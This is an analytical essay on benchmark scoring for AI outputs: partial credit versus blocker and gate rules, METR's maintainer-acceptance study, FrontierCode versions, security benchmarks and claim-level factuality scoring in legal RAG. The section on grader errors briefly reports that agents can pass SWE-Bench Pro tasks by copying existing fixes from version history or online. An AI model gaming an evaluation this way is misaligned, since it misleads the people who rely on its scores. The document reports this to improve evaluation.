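The usable rate probably lies between a model's full-credit rate and the share of its runs that pass every blocker and gate. For Claude Opus 5.5, blockers lowered the scores of 12.4 percent of runs and gates set the scores of another 2.2 percent to zero, so at most 85.4 percent passed them all. That leaves a range from 26.6 percent, the full-credit rate, to 85.4 percent, even if the graders made no mistakes. To narrow it, someone would have to decide which ordinary criteria a maintainer could do without.

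The caps and gates also have a small effect on the average. They affected almost 15 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's runs but lowered its overall score by only 3.7 points, because a capped run keeps much of its credit and many of the zeroed runs would have scored poorly anyway. Removing the caps and gates would not change the ranking of the seven models. They matter more on individual tasks. On a task about cancelling jobs in a queue, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6 percent.

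Vrdoljak and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that pass/fail scoring would push the weaker models' scores too close together. The four lowest-scoring models earned full credit on only 1.0 to 3.8 percent of runs. With partial credit, their scores range from 32.2 to 40.0 percent, and the best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is clearly ahead of the other three.

This is a good argument for using partial credit to compare models or track their progress. A rise from 32 to 40 percent in partial credit can show a developer that a model has improved, when a rise from 1 to 4 percent in full credit might not reliably show it. But someone deciding whether to merge Gemini's changes without review needs to know that fewer than one in 25 earned full credit. The absolute scores are also weak evidence about routine programming, since Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that are hard for current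 models.

A stricter standard can reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. The better choice therefore depends on whether the user can check several attempts and keep the best, or must rely on one.

### How far a failure should spread

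A gate doesn't have to zero the whole output. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web-research tasks, arranges its criteria in a tree, with an average of 50 nodes per task. Each criterion at the bottom scores 0 or 1, and every higher node gets its score from the nodes directly below it, some of which are *critical*. The benchmark calls its rule "gate-then-average":

- If any critical node scores less than 1, the node above it scores 0.
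- If all critical nodes score 1, the node above them gets the average of the non-critical nodes.
- If there are only critical nodes and all of them score 1, the node above them scores 1.

One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. If the wardrobe fails a critical requirement, it scores 0, but the other four pieces can still bring the total to 0.8. If the answer exceeds the budget, the whole answer scores 0. The tree lets the evaluator specify how much of the score each defect removes, because a bad wardrobe doesn't make the rest of a shopping list unusable, as a wrong profit figure does to a valuation. Some nodes also depend on earlier ones. If a task asks for a paper and then its first author's email address, an answer that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for the address.

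Mind2Web 2 reports both the average score and the share of tasks with a perfect score. The best system in 2025, OpenAI Deep Research, averaged 0.54 and got a perfect score on 28 percent of tasks. People who tried 30 of the tasks averaged 0.79 and got a perfect score on 54 percent, so the gap between the two measures also appears in human results.

Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, used a similar tree for 120 tasks in PowerPoint but found gate-then-average too harsh, because an agent could make real progress and still score 0. They replaced it with a softer rule. When a node has both critical and non-critical nodes below it, its score is

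max{0, critical average − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical average)}.

An agent that completes two of three critical steps and earns half the non-critical marks scores about 0.52 in PPT-EVAL and 0 in Mind2Web 2. The two rules also differ when an agent completes every critical step but fails every non-critical one. That agent scores 0.70 in PPT-EVAL and 0 in Mind2Web 2, which averages only the non-critical marks once the critical steps pass.

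But the softer rule lacks the main advantage of a gate. If all the parts are critical, it becomes an arithmetic mean, and memos A and B tie at 0.9 again. Gandhi and colleagues therefore also report the share of perfect scores. Claude 4.5 Opus, working through the PowerPoint interface, averaged 0.57 and completed 45 percent of tasks perfectly, while people averaged 0.90 and completed 80 percent perfectly.

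To test the rubrics, annotators deliberately produced solutions completed to different degrees. The scores correctly categorized all the solutions with no progress and 89 percent of the perfect ones, but only 44 percent of those with "some progress" and 62 percent of those with "significant progress". Partial scores ranked solutions well overall, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.77, but it was much less clear how much credit a half-finished slide deserved than whether the work was finished.

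A well-designed rule can still fail if the judge applies it badly. Evaluators often write the rule into a prompt and ask a language model for a final score, so the model may apply a cap inconsistently or not at all. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model judge each criterion and uses ordinary code to apply the caps and gates. On four datasets, this method's scores exactly matched the reference scores more often than a standard scoring prompt's, by 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points. The method also did better than a weighted average on all four.

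*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found less benefit from changing the scoring rule. With the criteria and the judgments on them held fixed, neither new weights nor averaging within a hierarchy consistently improved results. But these variants all let good marks offset bad ones, so the result suggests that evaluators gain little by fine-tuning an average. It does not show what a gate would add.

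### Combining the steps of a solution

Researchers have compared the minimum, the product and the mean most directly in work on mathematical reasoning. A *process reward model* is an AI model that scores each step of a solution, while an *outcome reward model* scores the solution as a whole. Researchers typically use a process reward model by generating many solutions to a problem, combining the step scores for each one, and picking the solution with the highest combined score. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, which seems to favor the minimum or the product.

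In practice, the choice between the product and the minimum has made little difference. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem and was right 78.2 percent of the time with the product and 77.6 percent with the minimum. It adopted the product, but noted that this slightly favors solutions with fewer steps. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the maximum did poorly and that the mean did slightly better than the minimum. It still used the minimum, because one error invalidates a proof.

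These results do not establish that averaging is harmless, because the tests usually count a choice as right if the final answer is right. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, checked solutions by hand and found that many with correct answers contained faulty steps, especially on harder problems. Such tests do not penalize a rule for overlooking those steps, which is a problem for a mathematician who needs the proof, though not for someone who needs only the number.

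The best rule also depends on what the step scores mean. If people or an AI judge labelled each training step as correct or incorrect, a score estimates whether that step is sound. With these scores, Zhang and colleagues found that the product and the minimum worked better than the last step's score. Steps can also be labelled by Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model completes the solution several times from each step and the label reflects how often it reaches the right answer. Each score then estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, which already takes the earlier steps into account. Multiplying these scores counts the same information repeatedly, and using only the last step's score worked significantly better. *SPARE* (2025), which used another labelling method, also got its best results from the last step's score, and found that the minimum and product sometimes did worse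 than an outcome reward model.

The pass mark can matter as much as the rule for combining scores. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) scored each action by a computer-operating agent, scored the group of actions it belonged to, and combined the two scores. Multiplying them with a pass mark of 0.5 gave the same results on all five reported measures as averaging them with a pass mark of 0.8. With a high enough pass mark, an average can be as strict as a rule that rejects any output with a defective part. If an output has ten parts, each scored 0 or 1, a pass mark above 0.9 accepts only perfect outputs. For 200 parts, the pass mark would have to be above 0.995.

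Averaging blurs the differences between models. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, averaging the step scores gave the weakest model 77 percent of the top model's score. Under the benchmark's main rule, which includes a penalty for the first error, the weakest model got about 48 percent of the top model's score. Adding the penalties also brought the step scores closer to human judgments.

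### Weak abilities

A similar pattern may hold for the abilities a task requires. In *Law of the Weakest Link*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used their CrossEval benchmark to test 17 models on seven abilities, such as reasoning and image recognition, and on seven pairs of those abilities. They looked at 58 cases in which a model was clearly better at one ability in a pair than at the other. The model's score on tasks that needed both abilities was lower than its score for either one alone in 38 cases, and between the two but closer to the weaker one in the other 20.

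Claude 3 Haiku scored 56.8 on reasoning, 51.0 on image recognition and 49.9 on combined tasks, which needed both. Zhong and colleagues then wrote instructions to improve one ability at a time. Instructions for image recognition raised that score by 3.7 points and lowered reasoning by 1.4, while the score on combined tasks rose by 4.6. Instructions for reasoning raised that score by 2.9 points and lowered image recognition by 1.0, while the score on combined tasks fell by 3.5.

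So it seems better to improve a model's weaker ability than its stronger one, at least for these 2024 models. But CrossEval measured each ability on a separate set of prompts and didn't score the parts of a single answer. The combined tasks may also have been harder, although Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty consistent. Their "law" therefore doesn't directly support scoring a memo by its worst section.

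### What strict rules cost

Someone has to decide which requirements are fatal, and different people will choose different ones. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge grade reports about security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. A report passed only if it met every criterion. Using six handwritten criteria, the judge passed 95.8 percent of the correct reports, but using 12 written by an AI model, it passed only 4.2 percent. It rejected every flawed report with both sets. Nearly all the AI-written criteria that correct reports failed were for things the task didn't require, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

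A security manager might well want that recommendation, but a report without it can still be usable. The comparison probably overstates how well the handwritten criteria work, because their author knew which flaws the reports contained.

The same problem appeared with independent human labels. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers and summaries based on supplied texts, ten general criteria passed only 41 percent of the responses that annotators considered faithful to the source, while a judge asked for a single overall verdict passed 81 percent. The criteria did catch more of the unfaithful responses, 95 percent compared with 88 percent for the single verdict. One criterion, which prohibited conclusions that went beyond the source, failed about half of the faithful answers to questions. Annotators had accepted some light synthesis, which is hard to avoid when an answer draws on several passages.

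An evaluator can easily miss this excessive strictness because many test sets consist mostly of flawed outputs. Another set of AI-written criteria passed 5.6 percent of correct reports and failed 98.6 percent of flawed ones. These criteria would judge 89 percent of reports correctly if 90 percent of the reports were flawed, but only 52 percent if half were flawed. Asgari and colleagues therefore report the share of correct outputs that pass separately from the share of flawed outputs that fail.

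Strict rules also amplify grading errors. Suppose an output must meet 20 criteria, and the grader wrongly fails a perfect output on each one 2 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, only 0.98²⁰, or 66.8 percent, of perfect outputs pass. With an arithmetic mean, the same errors would lower the average score of perfect outputs only from 100 to 98 percent. To pass 95 percent of perfect outputs under the strict rule, the grader would have to keep false fails below about 0.26 percent per criterion.

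The independence assumption held up well in the security task. Asgari and colleagues multiplied the pass rates of the individual criteria on correct reports and came within two percentage points of the actual pass rate across 12 versions of the rubric. False fails compound less in KWBench because it has only five mandatory criteria per task. With a false-fail rate of 2 percent per criterion, 90 percent of perfect outputs would still pass. The rate would have to be about 22 percent for a perfect model to score 27.9 percent.

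A finer scoring scale doesn't necessarily make graders more consistent. When pairs of experts rated CrossEval responses from 1 to 5, they initially gave the same score only 34 percent of the time. After several rounds of revised guidelines, they agreed on only 55 percent of responses in the full dataset.

One remedy is to have several judges vote on each criterion, as *Autorubric* (2026) recommends. If three judges each wrongly fail a criterion 2 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority wrongly fails it about 0.12 percent of the time, and 97.7 percent of perfect outputs pass all 20 criteria. The gain is smaller if the judges make the same mistakes.

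Evaluators can also look for the criteria that wrongly reject the most outputs. Asgari and colleagues divide each failure equally among the criteria the output failed, so if a correct report fails three criteria, each is assigned a third of the failure. Adding up these shares over many reports shows which criteria mostly reject good work and which catch real flaws.

A simpler remedy is to allow one failed criterion. When Asgari and colleagues did this, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6 to 69.4 percent. But this also passes every flawed output that fails only one criterion. Such outputs are common enough to matter. When AI models revised the rubrics, they deleted 186 criteria, 78 of which had each been the only one to catch some flawed output. A memo with 39 correct claims and a wrong profit figure could easily fail only one criterion too.

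## Code that passes tests but cannot be merged

When someone proposes a change to a software project, the maintainers either merge it into the main code or send it back. Early evaluations of AI-written code measured how closely it resembled a person's solution, and later ones mostly ran tests on it. A few recent ones estimate whether a maintainer would accept the change, which comes closest to measuring the usable rate.

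### Similarity and tests

Suppose a shop needs a function that adds up an order and subtracts a discount. A programmer writes:

```python
def total_due(items, discount):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item.price * item.quantity
    return total - discount
```

An AI model writes the same function but puts a plus sign instead of the minus sign in the last line. A customer with $100 of goods and a $10 discount pays $110. Yet if each name, symbol and bracket counts as one token, 28 of the 29 tokens match the programmer's version.

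Researchers often scored code with BLEU, a similarity measure from machine translation. BLEU takes the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-token sequences that also occur in the reference, computes their geometric mean, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. The function with the wrong sign scores 94 percent, while a correct function that replaces the loop with one line, `return sum(i.price * i.quantity for i in items) - discount`, scores 34 percent.

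The same thing happens with real model output. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that programs that behaved differently from the reference solution often had higher BLEU scores than those that behaved the same. They scored programs by running tests instead, as most coding benchmarks have done since.

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. If the code adds a discount instead of subtracting it, a test with a $100 order and a $10 discount would expose the error, but a test with no discount would not, because adding zero and subtracting zero give the same total. Tests catch only failures someone thought to test for. They also reveal little about whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions or will be easy to change later, all of which matter to a maintainer.

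### What maintainers would accept

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source projects. A model receives an issue and the project's code and writes a change, which an automated grader tests. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers would merge the changes that pass.

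METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the issues. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released in 2025. The maintainers knew that some changes came from people, but not which ones. They either accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave their main reason for any rejection. The main analysis covered only changes that had passed the automated grader, and METR counted all the others as rejected.

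The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted 68 percent of them. METR treats this figure as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. All the human-written changes pass the automated grader, so the automated scores need no adjustment.

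The automated scores averaged 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. Even on the adjusted scale, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The adjustment relies on the assumption that maintainers reject sound AI-written changes as often as they rejected the human-written ones. They may have been more lenient with the human-written changes because some of that code was already in their projects and they could have recognized it. If so, the true baseline is below 68 percent and the adjusted gap is too large. The gap also varied a lot between projects, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so that reviewer's strictness may explain part of the result.

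METR also estimated the length of task that each model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes based on the automated grader's results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks have similar lengths.

### Why maintainers rejected the changes

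METR sorted the rejections of test-passing changes into four groups:

- Code quality: the code was verbose, badly styled or did not follow the project's standards.
- Breaking other code: the change solved the issue but damaged something else.
- Core functionality: the change did not properly solve the issue, or contained bugs.
- Other: the maintainer's reason was not recorded.

Many of the rejections were for code quality. Claude 4 Opus's changes were accepted barely more often than those of its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of them failed the tests and many more were rejected for quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mostly by writing cleaner code. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

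The 24-point gap does not show how often a single fatal defect spoils an otherwise good change. Verbose code may have small flaws on every line, like the memo in which all 40 claims were slightly off. A bug or a break elsewhere in the project is more likely to be a fatal defect. But a change can also fail because the model misunderstood the issue it was meant to solve, and a local repair won't fix that.

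The quality rejections were also substantive, since many of the changes that passed the tests needed more than minor fixes. The maintainers estimated how close each change was to being mergeable, as a percentage. The human-written changes averaged about 90 percent, and around 85 percent of them reached at least 80 percent. When METR counted any change above 80 percent as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still about half of their automated scores.

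The models had one attempt at each issue, whereas a human contributor can normally revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic style checks and tests that usually run on a proposed change. The study favored the models in other ways, because METR asked maintainers not to penalize missing tests and deleted debugging files that the models had left behind.

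The study's newest model dates from September 2025, so the results don't measure the models available at the end of 2026. It is also unclear how the gap between acceptance rates and automated scores was changing. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The tasks were also small, with human-written solutions changing about 17 lines on average.

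### Blockers in FrontierCode

METR needed maintainers to read every change, which is too slow for testing each new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to capture maintainers' judgment in advance. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped them write 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each task, and specified what a change would need before they would merge it.

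Some of these criteria are *blockers*, meaning that a maintainer would treat failing one as a reason to refuse the change. Failing the others, such as those on readability, would not necessarily prevent a merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change earns the combined weight of the criteria it meets. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, by contrast, failing a blocker only caps the score.

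FrontierCode has two measures. The *pass rate* is the share of attempts that clear every blocker, and the *score* also takes the other criteria into account. A failing attempt scores zero and a passing one can earn less than full marks, so the average score can't be higher than the pass rate. If the maintainers chose the right blockers, the pass rate is the better estimate of the usable rate. But most published comparisons give the score, including Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierCode 1.1*.

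The criteria cover much more than whether the change works. The grader also runs the agent's tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes on the broken code can't detect the problem. In the shop example, this check would reject a test that used an order with no discount. However, a test might satisfy the check merely because it calls a function that did not exist in the original code, even if it never examines what the function does.

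Other checks restrict the scope of a change. They can limit which files the agent edits and how many lines it adds, and a language model can check that the edits stay within a particular function. If an agent fixes a bug correctly but also rewrites three unrelated files, the maintainer has more to review and more things could break, but a test of the bug alone would still pass.

### A correct change that fails

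In one FrontierCode task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, the agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it everywhere the program prints a warning. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the usual channel for error messages.

The maintainer wanted each multi-line warning to go through a single call to `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for only the first line and sent the rest directly to `std::cerr`, C++'s standard error stream. A user would see the same text either way, but Claude's change failed a blocker and scored zero.

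The maintainer's objection is that Claude's version would cause problems when someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()`. If they changed it to send warnings to a log file, for example, only the first line of each long warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on the screen. The new function was meant to let a programmer change how warnings work in one place, and Claude's version partly defeats that purpose.

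Someone who only needs the program to print warnings today could use Claude's change as it is. A maintainer who expects to work on the code for years has a good reason to send it back, although fixing it would probably take a few minutes. The score of zero is reasonable as a measure of whether the maintainer could merge the change without edits, but it greatly understates how much of the work Claude had done.

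The example also shows how much a strict benchmark depends on unstated requirements. The agent was instructed to encapsulate all warnings in the new function, but the instructions did not specify how to write multi-line messages. An experienced programmer could infer that every line of a long warning had to be included. Lu and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions short to test whether agents can work out what a maintainer wants from the same information a human contributor would have.

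### Scores since June 2026

When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on the full set of 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent on the hardest 50. By September, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had reached 53.3 percent on the hardest 100, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 50.9 percent and Cognition's own SWE-2 had reached 50.0 percent.

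The September results come from a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1, so the rise from 34.3 to 53.3 percent may not be entirely due to better models. Epoch AI explains that version 1.1, among other changes, gives a score of zero to runs in which an agent looked up the solution online.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder set of tasks. It has 43 percent more blockers and draws on 55 percent more projects. The reference solutions change 89 percent more lines than those in version 1.1. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one part of the code also fixes the same bug in a similar part that the instructions didn't mention. Cognition gives scores for the same models on both versions:

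| Model | Version 1.1 | Difference in points | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | −9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | −10.5 | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | −26.1 | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | −19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | −21.2 | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | −26.5 | 17.7% |

The models didn't change between the two sets of scores, so scores from different versions can't be compared. The stricter version also changed the gaps between models. SWE-2 was less than 5 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and more than 21 points behind on version 2.0.

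Adding blockers lowers every model's score, but probably doesn't explain this pattern by itself. For a rough check, we can treat the scores as pass rates and assume that blockers fail independently. Adding 43 percent more blockers of the same difficulty, with no other changes, would then have brought Claude Opus 5.5 to about 42 percent and Kimi K3 to about 31 percent. Claude actually scored a little higher and Kimi much lower. The larger changes and less explicit requirements in version 2.0 seem to have been especially hard for the weaker models.

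*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on version 2.0 in November. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 percent and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1 percent, although Carbon ran at a medium effort setting and Fable at its second-highest. At its maximum setting, Fable worked longer and cost an average of $44.70 per task, but scored lower than at its second-highest.

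Fable 5.2's score of 49.1 percent shows that even one of the strongest models available often writes changes that a maintainer would send back, on tasks that people would gladly hand over. The score does not mean that the model can produce a mergeable change for only half of ordinary requests, because Cognition chose demanding tasks and an attempt that clears every blocker can still lose marks.

### Code that works but is not secure

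Security flaws are among the clearest examples of fatal defects in code. Suppose a website's login function pastes the username into a database query. The function works for every ordinary username and passes every test that uses one. But an attacker can enter a username that contains query code and change what the database does, perhaps logging in without a password. The flaw may be in a single line and take only a few characters to fix.

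When testing code for security, the relevant figure is the *joint rate*, the share of programs that both work and resist attack. A security test alone can pass a useless program, such as one that rejects every login. The joint rate also can't be calculated from separate averages. If 60 percent of programs work and 60 percent are secure, anywhere from 20 to 60 percent could be both.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler et al., 2025) measured how often models write web backends that both work and withstand attack. It runs functional tests on each program, then attacks it with exploits written by security experts. OpenAI's o1, the best model at the time, produced working programs for 62 percent of the 392 tasks. Across the models, the exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs.

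*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap using its new SusVibes benchmark, which consists of 200 tasks that involve adding features to existing open-source projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions for 61 percent of tasks, but only 10.5 percent of its solutions were also secure, so about five in six working solutions had a security flaw. Adding hints to the instructions about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem.

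The SusVibes figure probably overstates the risk in routine programming, because the researchers chose features that human programmers had originally implemented insecurely. Both studies also tested models that are now well out of date. The general point, that functional tests use a program as intended while attackers do not, is less likely to be out of date.

Some FrontierCode 2.0 tasks are security patches, and failing a security requirement in these tasks can be a blocker. While checking one of them, an AI agent run by Cognition found a vulnerability in the code that the project's developers had merged. Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

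### When the grader is wrong

All of these comparisons treat the grader's verdict as correct, but tests can fail good code as well as pass bad code. In 2026, OpenAI examined both kinds of error in two widely used benchmarks. It concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer meaningfully measured programming ability, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training and partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

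METR found little sign that the automated grader was rejecting valid changes. Its maintainers reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed the grader and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. That sample was not random, and with so few issues the true rate could be considerably higher. If it is, METR counted some acceptable changes as rejected, and the real gap between the automated scores and the maintainers' judgment is smaller than 24.2 points.

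OpenAI had advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task in detail, and a researcher made the final decision. Five software engineers also separately reviewed each flagged task. The researcher classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark, and the engineers classed 249, or 34.1 percent. Both figures may be too low, because no one reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

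Some problems lowered scores and others raised them. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular implementation, so they failed working code. Some instructions left out requirements or pointed the model towards the wrong behavior. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature and let incomplete changes pass. The engineers considered poor coverage the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agents' review.

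The top score on these tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed some of them, because passing every sound task would give it a score of only about 70 percent. The other 10 points would have to come from passing about a third of the broken tasks.

A model could pass a broken task by guessing an unstated detail or by submitting an incomplete change that the tests fail to catch. It could also copy the answer. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that, without safeguards, an agent can search the project's version history for the existing fix or download the corrected code. The copied fix would pass even an overly specific test, because the test was written for that exact code. Passing this way would provide almost no evidence that the agent could fix a new bug.

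OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Many of SWE-Bench Pro's faults come from reusing tests that developers wrote to check one change, after long discussions that the model isn't given.

FrontierCode's designers tried to keep bad solutions from passing and good ones from failing. To check for both errors, each task's author submits a deliberately wrong solution and then a correct but unusual one. When a correct solution uses different function names from the reference, a language model can adapt the tests to fit. Lu and colleagues report an 81 percent reduction in errors compared with SWE-Bench Pro, but they apply the figure to false positives (bad changes that pass) in one place and to all misclassifications in another.

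Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training. This also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro. An outside audit matters because Cognition sells coding agents and ranks its own model on the benchmark. The drop in SWE-2's score on version 2.0 is some evidence that Cognition did not design the new tasks to favor its own model, but it doesn't replace an independent check of the blockers.

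Even merged human code is an imperfect standard for such a check. In 80 percent of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition's reviews often found that the original missed subtle cases. METR's maintainers would have sent back about a third of the human-written changes their projects had already accepted.

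## Documents, spreadsheets and translations

Evaluators can't test a contract or a doctor's note by running it, as they can with code. Instead, they usually split a document into separate claims, check each one against a trusted source, and report the share that the source supports.

### Scoring a text claim by claim

Min and colleagues (2023) set the pattern with FActScore, which they tested on AI-written biographies. It has three steps:

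1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. A checker looks for evidence on each statement, in this case on Wikipedia, and decides whether the evidence supports it.
3. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the total.

ChatGPT scored 58 percent at the time.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-written answers on Reddit, illustrates the first step with a sentence advising someone to call their provider because a charge may be reversible and other users have disputed it successfully. The sentence makes three claims, any of which could be false while the other two are true.

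How finely to split a text into claims is partly a matter of choice, and *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the choice changes the score. Suppose only the profit is wrong in the sentence "Founded in Leeds in 1998, the company made a profit of $12 million". Half of the claims are correct if the founding counts as one claim, and two-thirds are correct if the place and the year count separately, but a buyer would be equally misled.

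Later methods mostly improve the splitting and checking. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes SAFE, which searches the web for evidence, and VeriScore, which extracts only the claims that evidence could settle. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), VeriScore was also one of the first methods to use neighbouring sentences when extracting a claim. In *EAVer* (2026), an agent rates its confidence in each claim, groups claims about the same person or thing, and can skip the search if it is highly confident about the whole group. This saves time, but the agent may never search for evidence on a false claim that it rates as certain. Other methods filter out doubtful claims before delivery. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this with a calibrated threshold.

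Counting claims can also make a document look worse than it is. In the due-diligence memo, the wrong profit figure would also make the valuation and the suggested loan wrong, so a grader would count three errors that come from one mistake. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a rule in German examination law for such cases. If a student's reasoning goes wrong only because of an earlier mistake, the examiner may not penalize that mistake again. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on such follow-on errors.

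### From wrong claims to flawed answers

A few studies report both the share of unsupported claims and the share of answers that contain at least one. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, examined eight systems that retrieve passages of law and then answer questions about them. Some questions concerned the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and others a national civil code in French. A claim counted as unsupported if the evidence contradicted it or simply did not back it up. Four of the systems had these results on the 149 GDPR questions (BM25 and E5 are two methods of finding passages):

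| System | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |

The two GPT-4 systems had almost the same rate of unsupported claims, but one wrote answers twice as long, and about 50% more of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. GPT-5's claims were about a third as likely to be unsupported as Mixtral's, but its answers were three times as long, so they were only slightly more likely to be free of unsupported claims.

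Unsupported claims also clustered in some answers. GPT-5's GDPR answers contained 51 of them, or 0.34 per answer. No unsupported claims appeared in 79.9 percent of answers, compared with the 71.0 percent expected if the claims had been independent. The spread of the counts implies a clustering parameter of about 0.4, for which the negative binomial model from chip manufacturing predicts that 78 percent of answers would have none. The fit is encouraging, but the result comes from only one system on one set of questions.

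Despite the clustering, 220 of the 338 flawed GDPR answers across all eight systems, or 65 percent, contained exactly one unsupported claim. A lawyer correcting a flawed answer would therefore often have only one unsupported claim to find and fix.

None of these figures measures how often answers are usable. An answer with an unsupported claim can still be usable if the claim is true or too minor to matter. An answer that leaves out a crucial exception can score 100 percent, because the omission adds no false claim to count.

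The rates also depend heavily on who writes the questions. Das and colleagues repeated the test with 142 questions drafted by a legal expert and concluded that the main trends held. But on the civil code, the share of flawed answers from BM25 with GPT-5 rose from 8.3 to 33.8 percent. That system had been the best of the eight on the original civil-code questions, but on the new ones it did no better than one of the systems built on Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. The share fell for the two GPT-4 systems, from 15.5 to 9.9 percent with BM25 and from 9.5 to 8.5 percent with E5.

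Clustering was stronger in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small test of three AI tools on questions about a set of documents. Twelve of the 40 answers contained unsupported material. Gemini averaged four instances per flawed answer, NotebookLM three and ChatGPT 1.5, or about 31 in total. If the instances had occurred independently, only 46 percent of answers would have been clean, rather than the actual 70 percent.

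#### OpenAI's two error rates

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one *major* error. The second measure is closer to what a user needs because it doesn't count responses that have only trivial mistakes. The prompts resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and a language model with web access grades the responses.

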